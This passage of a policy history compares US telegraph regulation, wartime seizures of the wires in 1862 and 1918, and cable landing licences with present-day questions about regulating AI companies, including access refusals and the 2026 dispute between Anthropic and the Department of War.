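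The judges, mostly in the rural South and Midwest, reasoned that a telegraph company was a "public service corporation". Because it controlled access to something the public could not do without, it owed its customers more than an ordinary business did. The judges compared its contract with a sender to a promise of marriage, since breaking such a promise was one of the few wrongs for which courts already compensated distress. They applied the duty equally to black and white, rich and poor customers.

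Atkinson argues that the doctrine helped form the later category of public utility and might support a duty on Meta to protect teenagers on Instagram. The doctrine was short-lived and many courts rejected it, so it is weak legal authority. But its reasoning still matters. The more a company could tell about what a message meant to a customer, the harder it was to excuse the company's carelessness.

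### Unequal prices for the same news

Two daily papers in Lincoln, Nebraska, received AP dispatches over Western Union's wires. The *Lincoln Daily Call* paid $5 per hundred words, while the *Nebraska State Journal* paid $1.50. The *Call* sued Western Union in April 1891. According to the Nebraska Supreme Court's opinion in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Call Publishing Co.*, the complaint also cited a contract between the AP and Western Union that restricted the *Call*.

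The Call won before a jury, but the state's highest court ordered a new trial because the Call had to prove that the difference in price was unreasonable, not just that it existed. The Call won again at the second trial, where the judge told jurors that different conditions of service could justify different charges and that the paper could recover only the unjustified part of the difference. If serving the Call had cost $1 more per hundred words, for example, it could have recovered $2.50 of the $3.50 difference.

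Western Union then argued that no law applied, because the dispatches crossed state lines and only Congress, which had not acted, could regulate them. It also pointed out that it had accepted the Telegraph Act of 1866, which had helped it defeat the Pensacola company. In April 1901 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this. Justice David Brewer wrote that the argument would leave customers "absolutely at the mercy of the carriers". Companies that the state had given special powers, such as the power to take land, owed the public equal treatment in return. Any difference in price had to reflect a difference in service and be reasonably proportionate to it.

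The ruling closed a gap in the law, but it took ten years and a newspaper with the money for two trials and two rounds of appeals. It also left the AP free to choose its members, which the AP did until an antitrust ruling in 1945 made it admit them on equal terms. Kovarik writes, without giving a source, that when two competing news services appeared in 1907 and 1909, the Justice Department made Western Union carry their reports at equal rates.

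### Congress gives the job to a commission

In June 1910 the U.S. Congress passed the Mann-Elkins Act, which put telegraph, telephone and cable companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator Congress had created in 1887. The act declared these companies common carriers, which the Supreme Court had refused to do in Primrose's case, and required all their charges to be "just and reasonable". Companies could still charge different rates for different classes of message, including press, government, night, repeated and unrepeated. Cheap press rates and the pricing Primrose had challenged were therefore legal if the rates were reasonable. The Commission could strike down a rate and set a new one.

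The Interstate Commerce Commission hardly used its power over telegraphs. Herring and Gross (1936), in *Telecommunications*, found that it never dealt comprehensively with telegraph rates. It set up no unit for communications and spread the work among staff who were busy with railways. It did standardise the companies' accounts and begin valuing their property, which it needed to do to judge whether their profits were fair. It issued a tentative valuation of Western Union in March 1928, eighteen years after the 1910 Act, and had not finished when Congress transferred the job to the new Federal Communications Commission in 1934. A congressional report that year, quoted in History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation*, found "little, if any, Federal regulation" of communications rates and blamed Congress for not funding it.

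Herring and Gross add that the Commission received few complaints. They also thought competition made telegraph regulation less pressing than telephone regulation. Some customers may have been content because the Postal Telegraph Company gave many of them an alternative. Others may have seen no point in complaining to an agency with no one assigned to the subject.

Meanwhile the Act weakened customers' existing protection. In *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Boegli* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states could no longer fine companies for delivering interstate telegrams late, because Congress had made the subject a national one. Customers who sent interstate telegrams lost the protection of a fixed penalty and had to rely on a federal regulator that rarely acted. State commissions still regulated messages within their own borders, but those were only about a quarter of Western Union's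 traffic.

The government secured much better terms for its own telegrams. By 1934, the rates the postmaster general set for them were generally 40 percent of the commercial rate, according to the FCC's *Third Annual Report* (1937).

### Treating AI as a utility

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying this body of law to AI because, it argues, a few entrenched companies control the chips, cloud computing and models that AI applications depend on. Its proposals include equal access, price regulation, and limits on suppliers that compete with their own customers. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought after the damage is done, and the Call's ten years in court support this preference. But the Commission also had such rules after 1910, and it lacked the staff to apply them.

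Equal prices are much easier to enforce than fair prices. To decide whether $5 was a fair price for a hundred words, a regulator had to know what Western Union's poles, wires and offices were worth, and the Commission could not settle that in 24 years. A jury checked for equal pricing by comparing two newspapers' bills and asking what justified the difference. Because AI companies replace their models within months, equal pricing is the more practical rule for them. Sitaraman described such a rule in a PBS interview, saying that AI companies would not be giving anything away but could not charge one business more than another.

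Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate, because the industry's structure is fairly stable. This is truer of cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate, than of models. The Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* focuses on the cloud, proposing to regulate it as a public utility and separate its ownership from the largest technology platforms. McNish (2026) uses an updated theory of natural monopoly to work out the proper role of each remedy, from antitrust to equal-treatment rules. This is more useful than deciding whether AI as a whole is a utility.

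In late 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government guarantee financing for data centres, then retreated after criticism. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that any such support should come with a duty to give all customers fair access. Congress set a similar condition in 1888, when it required railway and telegraph companies that had received federal land or loans to exchange messages with other telegraph companies on equal terms. A company that takes public money has little ground to object to such a condition, but the condition would not bind a company that builds with private capital.

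A new regulator would also be less independent than the one Congress created in 1887. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). An AI commission that ruled on who could be refused service would therefore answer to the White House. That would create a conflict of interest when the government was the customer in a dispute, as the Department of War was when Anthropic refused to lift limits on military use of its models.

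### Who may use the strongest models

AI companies already turn customers away. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which made tools for programmers, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, citing terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products, but said it would still allow testing for safety and performance. In September it barred companies whose majority owners are in China. OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models.

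The Windsurf case looks much like the Delaware one, in which a telephone company refused one telegraph company the terms it had given another. But the telegraph company had no other exchange to join, while Windsurf could buy models from OpenAI or Google. The reasoning in the Call's case is also hard to apply to AI companies, because Brewer tied the duty of equal treatment to powers the state had granted, and AI companies have no general power to take land. Congress would have to create the duty, and the argument for doing so would be stronger if one company got far ahead of the others.

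A refusal on safety grounds is different. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and few people would want a law requiring it to sell the model to anyone who paid.

### A carrier that has to understand the message

The operator at Brookville passed on Primrose's telegram perfectly without knowing what it meant. Telegraph companies could serve everyone because they did not need to understand what they carried. An AI model has to interpret a request to answer it, and the company that runs it can train it to refuse. Governments and the public expect it to refuse some requests, such as for help building a biological weapon, but a strict duty to serve would forbid those refusals.

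One option would be to require service for every lawful purpose. A Massachusetts regulatory commission tried this with stock prices in the 1910s. Telegraph companies sold a live feed of prices from the New York Stock Exchange, but only to customers the Exchange approved. The Exchange said it used this veto to keep out "bucket shops", where people bet on share prices without buying shares. When the Exchange rejected a Boston broker, the commission ordered the companies to supply any local customer who followed lawful rules and wanted the prices for a lawful use. In *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Foster* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because the service was interstate commerce, without deciding the merits of the lawful-use test.

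The test would work poorly for AI. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about how a virus spreads, and asking it is usually legal for both. Someone could also break a dangerous task into steps that each look harmless. And a customer who falsely claimed a lawful purpose to an AI company could do far more damage than a broker who did the same to a telegraph company to run an illegal betting shop.

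An AI company could also treat customers equally by refusing the same requests from everyone, but this would stop a hospital's security team from using a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's own network. The 1910 Act's classes of message suggest a better approach, in which the company offers a restricted service to a class of verified users, open to anyone who meets published conditions. The conditions would need outside review, because a company could write them to suit its partners, and expensive vetting would exclude small firms even if it applied equally to all.

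Access rules like these might also survive a free-speech challenge more easily than rules about what a model must write. In the 1945 AP case, the Supreme Court held that publishing news did not exempt the AP from laws on its business practices. That case concerned who could join the AP and on what terms, whereas AI companies would have a stronger objection to a law that dictated a model's answers.

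### Duties that still make sense

Publishing terms is the easiest duty to keep. A telegraph customer could read the price of a repeated message on the back of the form. An AI company could publish its prices, its categories of refusal and its conditions for restricted models, and give notice before changing them. Windsurf would still have lost its supply, but it would have had more time to find another.

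A rule requiring equal prices would need the flexibility that the Nebraska jury had, because large customers often cost less to serve per request and a discount can be fair. It is harder to compare the prices charged to outside customers with those a company charges its own products. An AI company that sells a model to makers of coding tools and also sells its own coding tool can undercut them by charging itself less. A regulator could ask for the company's internal price, but it would have to check that the figure was more than an accounting entry.

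A refused customer should get a reason and someone to appeal to. Fully explaining why a safety filter blocked a request could teach an attacker to evade the filter, so the company might tell the customer only the category of the reason and show the details to an independent reviewer. A company that refuses a customer for commercial reasons has no such need for secrecy.

The telegraph rule needs the most change on liability. AI companies cap their liability much as Western Union did, and OpenAI's consumer terms have capped it at the greater of $100 or a year's fees. Primrose lost partly because a telegraph clerk could not tell what his message was worth. An AI system handling the same purchase would have the quantity, 300,000 pounds of wool, and could prompt him to confirm the order first.

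## Government seizure in wartime

President Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph lines in 1862, during the Civil War, and Woodrow Wilson did the same in 1918. Both relied on men from the telegraph companies to run the lines. The Telegraph Act of 1866 was a milder measure that gave government telegrams priority over all others.

### The military telegraph of the Civil War

When the Civil War began in April 1861, the US Army had no electric telegraph service of its own. The War Department borrowed operators from the Pennsylvania Railroad, and the American Telegraph Company paid for the first military lines because Congress had set aside no money for them.

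On 31 January 1862 Congress authorised Lincoln to take possession of any railway or telegraph line whenever he judged that public safety required it. He could make rules for running the lines and place their staff under military discipline. Anyone who interfered with the government's use of them risked a court martial and the death penalty. Three commissioners would assess what the government owed the owners. The power to run the lines would last only as long as it took to put down the rebellion.

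Lincoln took possession of every telegraph line in the country from 26 February. His order banned unauthorised military news but was not otherwise intended to interfere with the companies' ordinary business. It put Anson Stager, general superintendent of Western Union, in charge of the lines, and Edward Sanford, president of the American Telegraph Company, in charge of screening messages. Both men kept their company jobs.

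Stager's organisation, the United States Military Telegraph, built about 15,000 miles of line for roughly $3 million. Most of its operators were civilians who answered to the secretary of war and to Stager, a telegraph executive, not to the generals whose messages they sent. General Ulysses Grant, who commanded the western armies, could not easily read his own coded messages without his operator. In the winter of 1863–64, he ordered the operator to give a staff officer the key to the War Department's cipher. The operator refused, because his orders were to share it with nobody, and gave way only when Grant threatened to punish him. Stager then removed the operator from his post, and Grant had to intervene on his behalf.

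By 1866 the War Department had released the companies' lines and given the companies most of the lines it had built in the South. The owners had little to complain about, because they had kept their private traffic throughout the war and their own managers had run the military service.

### Burleson's opportunity

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telegraph and telephone since 1913, and the First World War gave him a new argument for it. Wilson took over radio on the day the United States entered the war, 6 April 1917, and the railways that December. In January 1918 Representative James Aswell of Louisiana introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephone system, but it died in committee. On 27 June he made another attempt with a resolution covering telegraphs, telephones, cables and radio, but only for the length of the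 war.

Janson and Yoo, who give the most detailed account of the takeover, show that the case for urgency was thin. Burleson wrote to the House committee that government control would stop spies from using the wires, and that "paralysis of a large part of the system" threatened the war effort. By paralysis he meant a strike by the Commercial Telegraphers' Union, which wanted Western Union to accept unions. The union had called strikes for April and 8 July, but the government persuaded it to postpone the first and call off the second.

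A takeover was also a poor remedy for spying, since the same operators would still handle the messages. Congress did not outlaw tapping the seized lines or disclosing their messages until 29 October, three months after the takeover.

The House committee heard only three witnesses, Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of permanent public ownership. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, told a Senate committee he saw no need for the measure, although he had said publicly he would prefer a government takeover to giving in to a union. During the House debate, Martin Madden of Illinois complained that Wilson had not asked for the power, but said nobody would refuse the president anything he needed to win the war. Supporters then produced a letter from Wilson, and on 5 July the House passed the resolution by 222 to 4.

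The resolution limited the takeover in three ways:

- Control had to end when the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty.
- The government had to pay the owners just compensation, which the president would set. An owner who rejected his figure received 75 percent of it and could sue for the rest. If the president offered $8 million and the owner wanted $10 million, for example, the owner would receive $6 million and have to sue for the other $4 million, so refusing the offer meant less money at first.
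- The states kept their powers over taxation and their "lawful police regulations", except where these affected government messages or the companies' issue of stocks and bonds.

Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power to seize telegraph and telephone systems only if there was a telegraph strike, but the resolution granting that power did not include his promise. He signed the resolution on 16 July. Six days later, with no strike under way, he ordered the seizure of every such system in the country, effective at midnight on 31 July.

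### A takeover run by the companies

The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone system, and Congress had given it no detailed instructions. In *A Proclamation* (1918), Wilson told the companies' owners, managers and staff to carry on "in the usual and ordinary course" until Burleson decided otherwise. He also let the companies keep paying their regular dividends.

Burleson set up a Wire Control Board made up of himself, two Post Office colleagues and David Lewis, a former congressman who had campaigned for a government telephone system. He summoned Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, to Washington, and many people expected him to dismiss Vail. But Vail promised his company's full support, and when compensation came up he said, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson came to treat him as a confidential adviser.

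Vail had good reason to be satisfied with the contract that Burleson approved on 5 October. The government promised to maintain AT&T's dividend of $8 a share, pay its taxes and keep its equipment in repair. It also made a generous allowance for wear and tear and let AT&T keep collecting its 4.5 percent fee from its local companies. If the business lost money, the Treasury would make up the difference.

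In December Burleson handed daily operation to a new board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T. From January 1919, the companies' own managers ran the seized system for the government.

Burleson thought competing networks were wasteful and wanted a single national system. In August 1918 he ordered telephone companies to proceed with mergers and appointed a committee to arrange them. One of its members was Nathan Kingsbury, the AT&T vice-president whose 1913 promise to stop buying competitors still bound the company. Burleson approved 34 mergers of competing telephone systems. In November he ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one.

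Clarence Mackay, who controlled the Postal Telegraph Company and its sister the Commercial Cable Company, resisted. Wilson had signed the proclamation covering undersea cables on 2 November, nine days before the armistice, and Burleson took control of the cables a week after the armistice. When Mackay refused to combine his cables with Western Union's, Burleson removed the company's leaders from managing them and had Western Union, Mackay's rival, manage them instead. In March 1919 he also removed the company's officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and put a member of the operating board in charge.

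Burleson also raised prices:

- From late August 1918, new telephone subscribers paid an installation charge of $5 to $15, depending on their monthly rate. Burleson said its purpose was to save scarce labour and materials. After the armistice he cut it to $3.50 and kept it as an ordinary charge, which AT&T had wanted for years.
- Long-distance telephone rates rose by 20 percent in January 1919, after persistent lobbying by Vail. Calls late at night became cheaper, to spread the load on the lines.
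- Local telephone rates and telegraph rates also went up. Burleson defended the 20 percent rise in telegraph rates by pointing out that other prices had doubled.

The telephone rate increases came to about $50 million. Costs had risen, as AT&T's payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919 and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. But many people had supported public ownership because they expected a service without profits to be cheaper.

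### The losses and the strikes

Even with higher prices, the telephone system lost money. The government owed AT&T about $13 million under the contract, but AT&T forgave $4 million for a quick settlement. After that reduction, payments to the other telephone and telegraph companies brought the Treasury's total bill to just over $13 million. This was about 0.7 percent of Burleson's $1.8 billion estimate of the value of the country's telegraph and telephone property, so the loss was embarrassing but not ruinous. Kingsbury blamed the loss on delay, saying that the government "could not get the rates up as soon as the expenses went up".

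Labour relations were also poor. Before the takeover, Burleson had told Congress that employees of a government wire service should not belong to any outside organisation. Later he said that the Post Office would treat union and non-union workers alike, and he appointed a committee to study pay. In April 1919 telephone operators struck across much of New England. Burleson declared that a strike by government employees was "not permissible", and warned Wilson that paying every operator in the country what the Boston operators demanded would cost nearly $52 million. That was slightly more than all his telephone rate increases combined, so agreeing would have meant a larger deficit or another rise in rates. Telegraph operators struck in June.

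The prospect of a telegraph strike had been the strongest argument for the takeover, but public control did not prevent one. The government became the employer, facing workers who wanted more and customers who did not want to pay for it.

State regulators were angry too, because they had previously controlled local telephone rates. In ten states they won injunctions against $16 million of the increases. South Dakota's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, and on 2 June 1919 the Court ruled eight to one for the federal government. Chief Justice Edward White held that Congress could take over the companies under its war power, and that a state had no authority over the prices of a service the United States was running. South Dakota also argued that conditions in July 1918 did not justify the takeover, and questioned the motives behind it. White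 replied that this was at most a claim of abuse of discretion, which courts could not review.

### Why the government gave the wires back

On 29 November 1918, less than three weeks after the armistice, Burleson sent Wilson a draft message to Congress, written in the president's voice, titled *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (1918). The draft urged Congress to extend government control and arrange to buy the companies. It valued Western Union at no more than $155 million and AT&T's system at about $1.2 billion, and argued that the 1866 Act still gave the government the right to buy the telegraph lines.

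Burleson also argued that the purchase could pay for itself in about 25 years, because the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies. The claim holds if the government's interest rate was about 2¼ percentage points lower, for example 4.5 percent against 6.75 percent. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that new capital cost AT&T nearly 7 percent, so Burleson's assumption was reasonable. But his plan also needed customers' payments to cover the running costs, which they did not during his year in charge.

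In December 1918 the chairman of the House post office committee introduced a resolution to have Postmaster General Burleson negotiate the purchase of telephone lines. In January the committee's majority instead recommended returning the wires at the end of 1919. By the May and June hearings, Burleson had almost no allies left. The companies wanted their property back, state regulators wanted to set rates again, and unions thought they could bargain better with private employers. Aswell said he owed Congress an apology for his resolution authorizing the takeover if government control meant higher prices.

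Wilson signed the repeal on 11 July 1919, and the companies regained control at midnight on 31 July. The time limit in the 1918 resolution depended on a peace treaty and had not yet expired. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not exchange ratifications of a separate treaty with Germany until November 1921. Without the repeal, Burleson or his successor could have run the wires for two more years. The limit still helped because it meant Burleson had to ask Congress for permanent ownership, but opposition to his policies ended control early.

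### What outlasted wire control

AT&T kept the installation charge, and the repeal act left Burleson's rate increases in force for up to four months, which gave the companies time to make their case to state regulators. Janson and Yoo also trace nationally uniform long-distance rates to this period, with city callers helping to pay for rural service. States applied the same idea within their borders in the 1920s.

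Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson did more than Vail to bring back the telephone monopoly. AT&T's share of the country's telephones had fallen to about half by 1907 but rose to 80 percent by 1934. The 34 mergers can explain only a small part of that rise. Burleson's advice on leaving was probably more important. He urged Congress to let telephone and telegraph companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and in 1921 Congress allowed this for telephone companies.

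Radio did not go back to its old owners. The Navy thought the American Marconi Company was under British influence, so it asked General Electric to set up a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Marconi's American business passed to RCA in exchange for shares. Officials who reorganize an industry under a temporary wartime power can change it permanently, even though the power expires.

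The failure of wire control also ended the campaign for a postal telegraph as a serious political cause. Even so, on 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended giving the president new emergency authority over wires (*Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems*, 1941). The committee stressed that it did not favour government ownership and that no agency planned to run the networks. Congress enacted the powers in January 1942, and they are still law.

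| | Act of 1862 | Resolution of 1918 | Law of 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the president can act | When public safety requires it | During the war, when national security or defence requires it | In a war or threat of war, when national security and defence require it |
| What he can do | Take and run the lines, and put staff under military discipline | Supervise or take over any system, and run it | Suspend regulations, close a facility, or let a government department use or control it |
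| When the power ends | When the rebellion no longer requires it | When he proclaims the exchange of ratifications | Six months after the war or threat, or earlier if Congress votes for it |
| Who sets the payment | Three commissioners, who report to Congress | The president, with a right to sue | The president, with a right to sue |

The 1942 law suits an emergency better than the 1918 resolution, because it lets the president take one cable or exchange that the Army needs without taking responsibility for every telephone bill in the country. Its time limits are weaker than they look, because a "threat of war" can last for decades. The law also lets Congress end the powers early by a vote that does not go to the president for signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use such votes to overrule the executive.

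### The Department of War and Anthropic

The companies that the government took over in 1918 did not object to carrying its telegrams, whereas its 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about how it could use the company's product. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

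Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account of the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", which let him exclude Anthropic from the department's purchasing. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

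The department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms, but never did so. Using it would have been the closest parallel to 1918, because the government would have been commanding a private company to supply it. It is unclear whether the Act allows this, since Congress wrote it to put military orders first and expand production, rather than to rewrite a supplier's conditions of use.

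Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed:

- In late March, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures.
- On 8 April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military purchasing during a conflict.
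- On 27 August Lin ruled finally for Anthropic, according to news reports quoted by CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting.
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It held that the department had ample support for finding a risk that the law covered.
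- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, both results can stand because they concern different laws.

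The judges differ mainly over how closely a court should examine the government's reasons. Lin noticed that the reasons contradicted each other. The department could use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic only if the company was essential to national security, yet the label treated it as a danger. The department also kept negotiating after applying the label, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The majority in Washington thought the choice belonged to the secretary of war. Its approach is close to that of Chief Justice White, who declined to examine Wilson's motives in the South Dakota case.

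The majority can hold its position without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". An army has a real problem if it depends on a product it cannot inspect from a supplier it does not trust. But the same concern would apply to any company's model, and the department singled out Anthropic after a quarrel over terms. Simply buying from another supplier would also have addressed the concern.

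Exclusion is milder than seizure in some ways. Anthropic kept its company and its other customers, and the department could buy from competitors, while the country had only two large telegraph companies in 1918. But the 1918 takeover needed a vote of Congress, and the government compensated the owners, whereas Hegseth needed only an existing purchasing law, and Anthropic got nothing for the business it lost. The government also has milder tools than seizure for controlling a company's models, such as the export-control order of June 2026.

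The department wanted Anthropic to accept that the military would stay within the law, while Anthropic wanted its two limits in the contract. Wilson's broken assurance supports putting the limits in writing. In 1918 Congress accepted a spoken limit on a power it was granting in general terms, and the limit lasted less than a week. This does not show that a supplier should write the limits, and a company's veto over military operations would be hard to defend if Congress had debated the same uses and approved them.

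### Does a seized laboratory lose what its staff know?

Wire control also tests one of the main practical arguments against seizing an AI company. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has a few years' experience on the technical side of such a lab, argues that much of what makes a leading model possible is in the heads of a small number of researchers. California does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. A government that takes the computers and replaces the directors still cannot make these people stay or do their best work.

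jhallard imagines how the dispute with Anthropic might have escalated. The government forces the company to hand over an existing model, which falls behind the leaders within about three months. It then demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because Anthropic trained it to. So the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model, and the work takes twice as long as usual because staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. A few senior researchers resign, investors take fright, and the government has to rescue the company in return for seats on its board. By the end, it controls a laboratory that is no longer among the leaders.

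Burleson's Post Office could not run the telephone system without telephone managers, so it left them in place. The managers did not resign or slow down their work, because the arrangement suited them. It guaranteed a dividend, raised rates and allowed mergers. Kingsbury told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in AT&T's operations, and that government control had done no harm beyond a slight loss of morale and some pressure on wages.

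A government could treat an AI company the same way, guaranteeing its investors a return and leaving its executives in charge. It would probably keep most of the researchers, as long as it did not ask for work they found unacceptable. But it would get much less control than "seizure" suggests, because the executives would be advising it on what to ask for, as Vail advised Burleson.

The Commercial Cable Company is a better test, because Burleson did remove its leaders. He could do so because another cable company's managers knew the same trade. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be handing a laboratory's models to a competitor's engineers. They could probably keep the existing models running, much as Western Union's managers could keep messages moving through Mackay's cables. Making the next model would be harder, because the new team would need to know why the old one had made hundreds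 of choices that nobody wrote down. jhallard makes a similar distinction between computer chips, which any laboratory can install, and methods that work only with one laboratory's designs.

AI research is also harder to supervise than telegraph work, because a supervisor can see whether an operator has sent a message but can't easily tell whether a researcher has stopped having good ideas. The military discipline that Lincoln could impose in 1862 might therefore have been enough to keep the wires working. But compulsion was not reliable even with operators, who struck in 1919 after Burleson told them that striking was not permitted.

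In jhallard's scenario, public confrontations with the government are enough to frighten investors, even before it has seized anything. Events since February 2026 count against that step. Anthropic went through the threat, the label and months in court, and then sold shares to the public in November. But the government never forced the company to retrain a model, so the step in which senior researchers leave has not been tested.

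The strongest objection to the argument comes from jhallard. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor. METR estimates that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI's help with research, which suggests that this change has begun. If it continues, a government that seized the data centres and the models could carry on most of the research even if the staff resigned.

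## Licences to operate and control of undersea cables

Governments could usually seize a telegraph company only in wartime, but undersea cables gave them a way to control one in peacetime. A cable was useless until both ends came ashore, and each shore belonged to a state. When the Commercial Cable Company wanted to connect Miami with Havana in 1920, it applied to Washington for permission to land the cable in Florida, while its Cuban affiliate applied to the Cuban government for the other end, according to *The Second Assistant Secretary of State (Adee) to the Minister in Cuba*. A government could refuse this permission, called a landing licence, or grant it in return for something.

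### Grant's four conditions

In 1869 a French company wanted to land a cable in the United States under a French concession that shut out every competitor. Congress had passed no law on the subject. President Ulysses Grant let the cable land only after the company gave up its exclusive rights and France agreed to admit American cables on equal terms. He told Congress what happened next in his message of December 1875, printed in his *State of the Union Addresses*. The owners of the British Atlantic cables soon took control of the French one, and customers lost the competition they had been promised. Grant said that until Congress acted, he would apply four conditions to any new foreign cable:

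- The country at the other end had to let American companies land there and connect to its land lines.
- The owners could not merge with another cable company or agree with one on prices.
- Official messages of the two governments went first.
- The governments could cap the company's charges.

Grant set the second condition because reciprocity had opened the French shore but, to his disappointment, had not kept prices down. Congress did not turn any of this into law for 46 years. In the meantime, some cables landed with an act of Congress, some with a president's permission and some with neither.

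### Destroyers off Miami

After the First World War, Western Union wanted a route to Brazil, where a British firm, the Western Telegraph Company, had a monopoly on cables between the country's ports. Brazil had offered a concession to an agent, but its terms barred the cable from running "directly or indirectly" to the Antilles or landing anywhere except Belém. Western Union blamed these restrictions on the British company's influence, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Brazil (Morgan)*. It also made a contract with that company, under which the British firm would lay a cable from Brazil to Barbados and Western Union would lay one from Barbados to Miami Beach.

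President Woodrow Wilson refused to let the cable land. The acting secretary of state, Norman Davis, told a Senate committee that it would connect with a line that had a monopoly in Brazil, and that the refusal followed American precedent, the Morning Oregonian (1920) reported. The refusal applied Grant's first condition to an American company because of its partner.

Western Union sent the cable ship anyway. Wilson ordered five destroyers to the Florida coast to stop the landing, by force if necessary, according to the Dominion's *Blocking a Cable* (1920). The British ship *Colonia* arrived on 6 August and stayed outside the three-mile limit, where American waters ended. The admiral commanding the destroyers went aboard, and the British ambassador told the captain to wait for instructions. At one point a warship fired a warning shot at a cable-laying ship, according to the newspaper editorial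 *Cable Dispute Means Much*. Western Union left the end of its cable tied to a buoy just over three nautical miles from the beach.

Western Union then tried to get around the blockade. It already had three cables between Key West and Cuba, and it proposed to splice one of them into the unfinished Barbados line. Wilson withdrew the permit for the cable that crossed an Army base and offered a new permit covering all three, which the company refused. In *The Minister in Cuba (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Long (1920), the American minister in Havana, reported hearing that Cuba's president would suspend Western Union's concession if Washington asked. His source was the local attorney for All America Cables, Western Union's American competitor in South America.

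All America had monopolies of its own on the west coast of the continent. The refusal at Miami upheld a principle, but it also protected All America, which had lobbied for the refusal. The principle was probably the main reason, since it was fifty years old and the State Department kept to it under the next president. Still, companies have reason to support licensing when it can keep out a competitor.

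The government also took Western Union to court, but in February 1921 Hand (1921), in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, refused to issue an order against the landing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with him in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921), finding that past practice was too mixed to give the president this power. The judges were also inclined to think that Western Union already had a right to land under the Telegraph Act of 1866, the law under which the Pensacola company had lost its case.

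### The Act of 1921

According to the news report *Foreign Cables*, the new secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told Congress that the litigation had created an emergency, and the Senate passed a bill on 19 May. It became law eight days later. The *Act of May 27, 1921*, now usually called the Cable Landing License Act, barred anyone from landing or operating a cable between the United States and another country without a written licence from the president. Operators of cables already in use had ninety days to get one.

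The president could refuse or revoke a licence on three grounds: to win landing rights for American cables abroad, to protect American interests in other countries, or to promote national security. He could also attach conditions to keep rates and service "just and reasonable". The first ground let him use licences as bargaining leverage without having to claim that a cable was dangerous.

The Act also limited the president's power. He had to give notice and hold a hearing before he refused or revoked a licence, and he could not give anyone exclusive landing rights. Wilson had used destroyers against unlicensed cables, but under the Act courts could order them removed. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and a year in prison.

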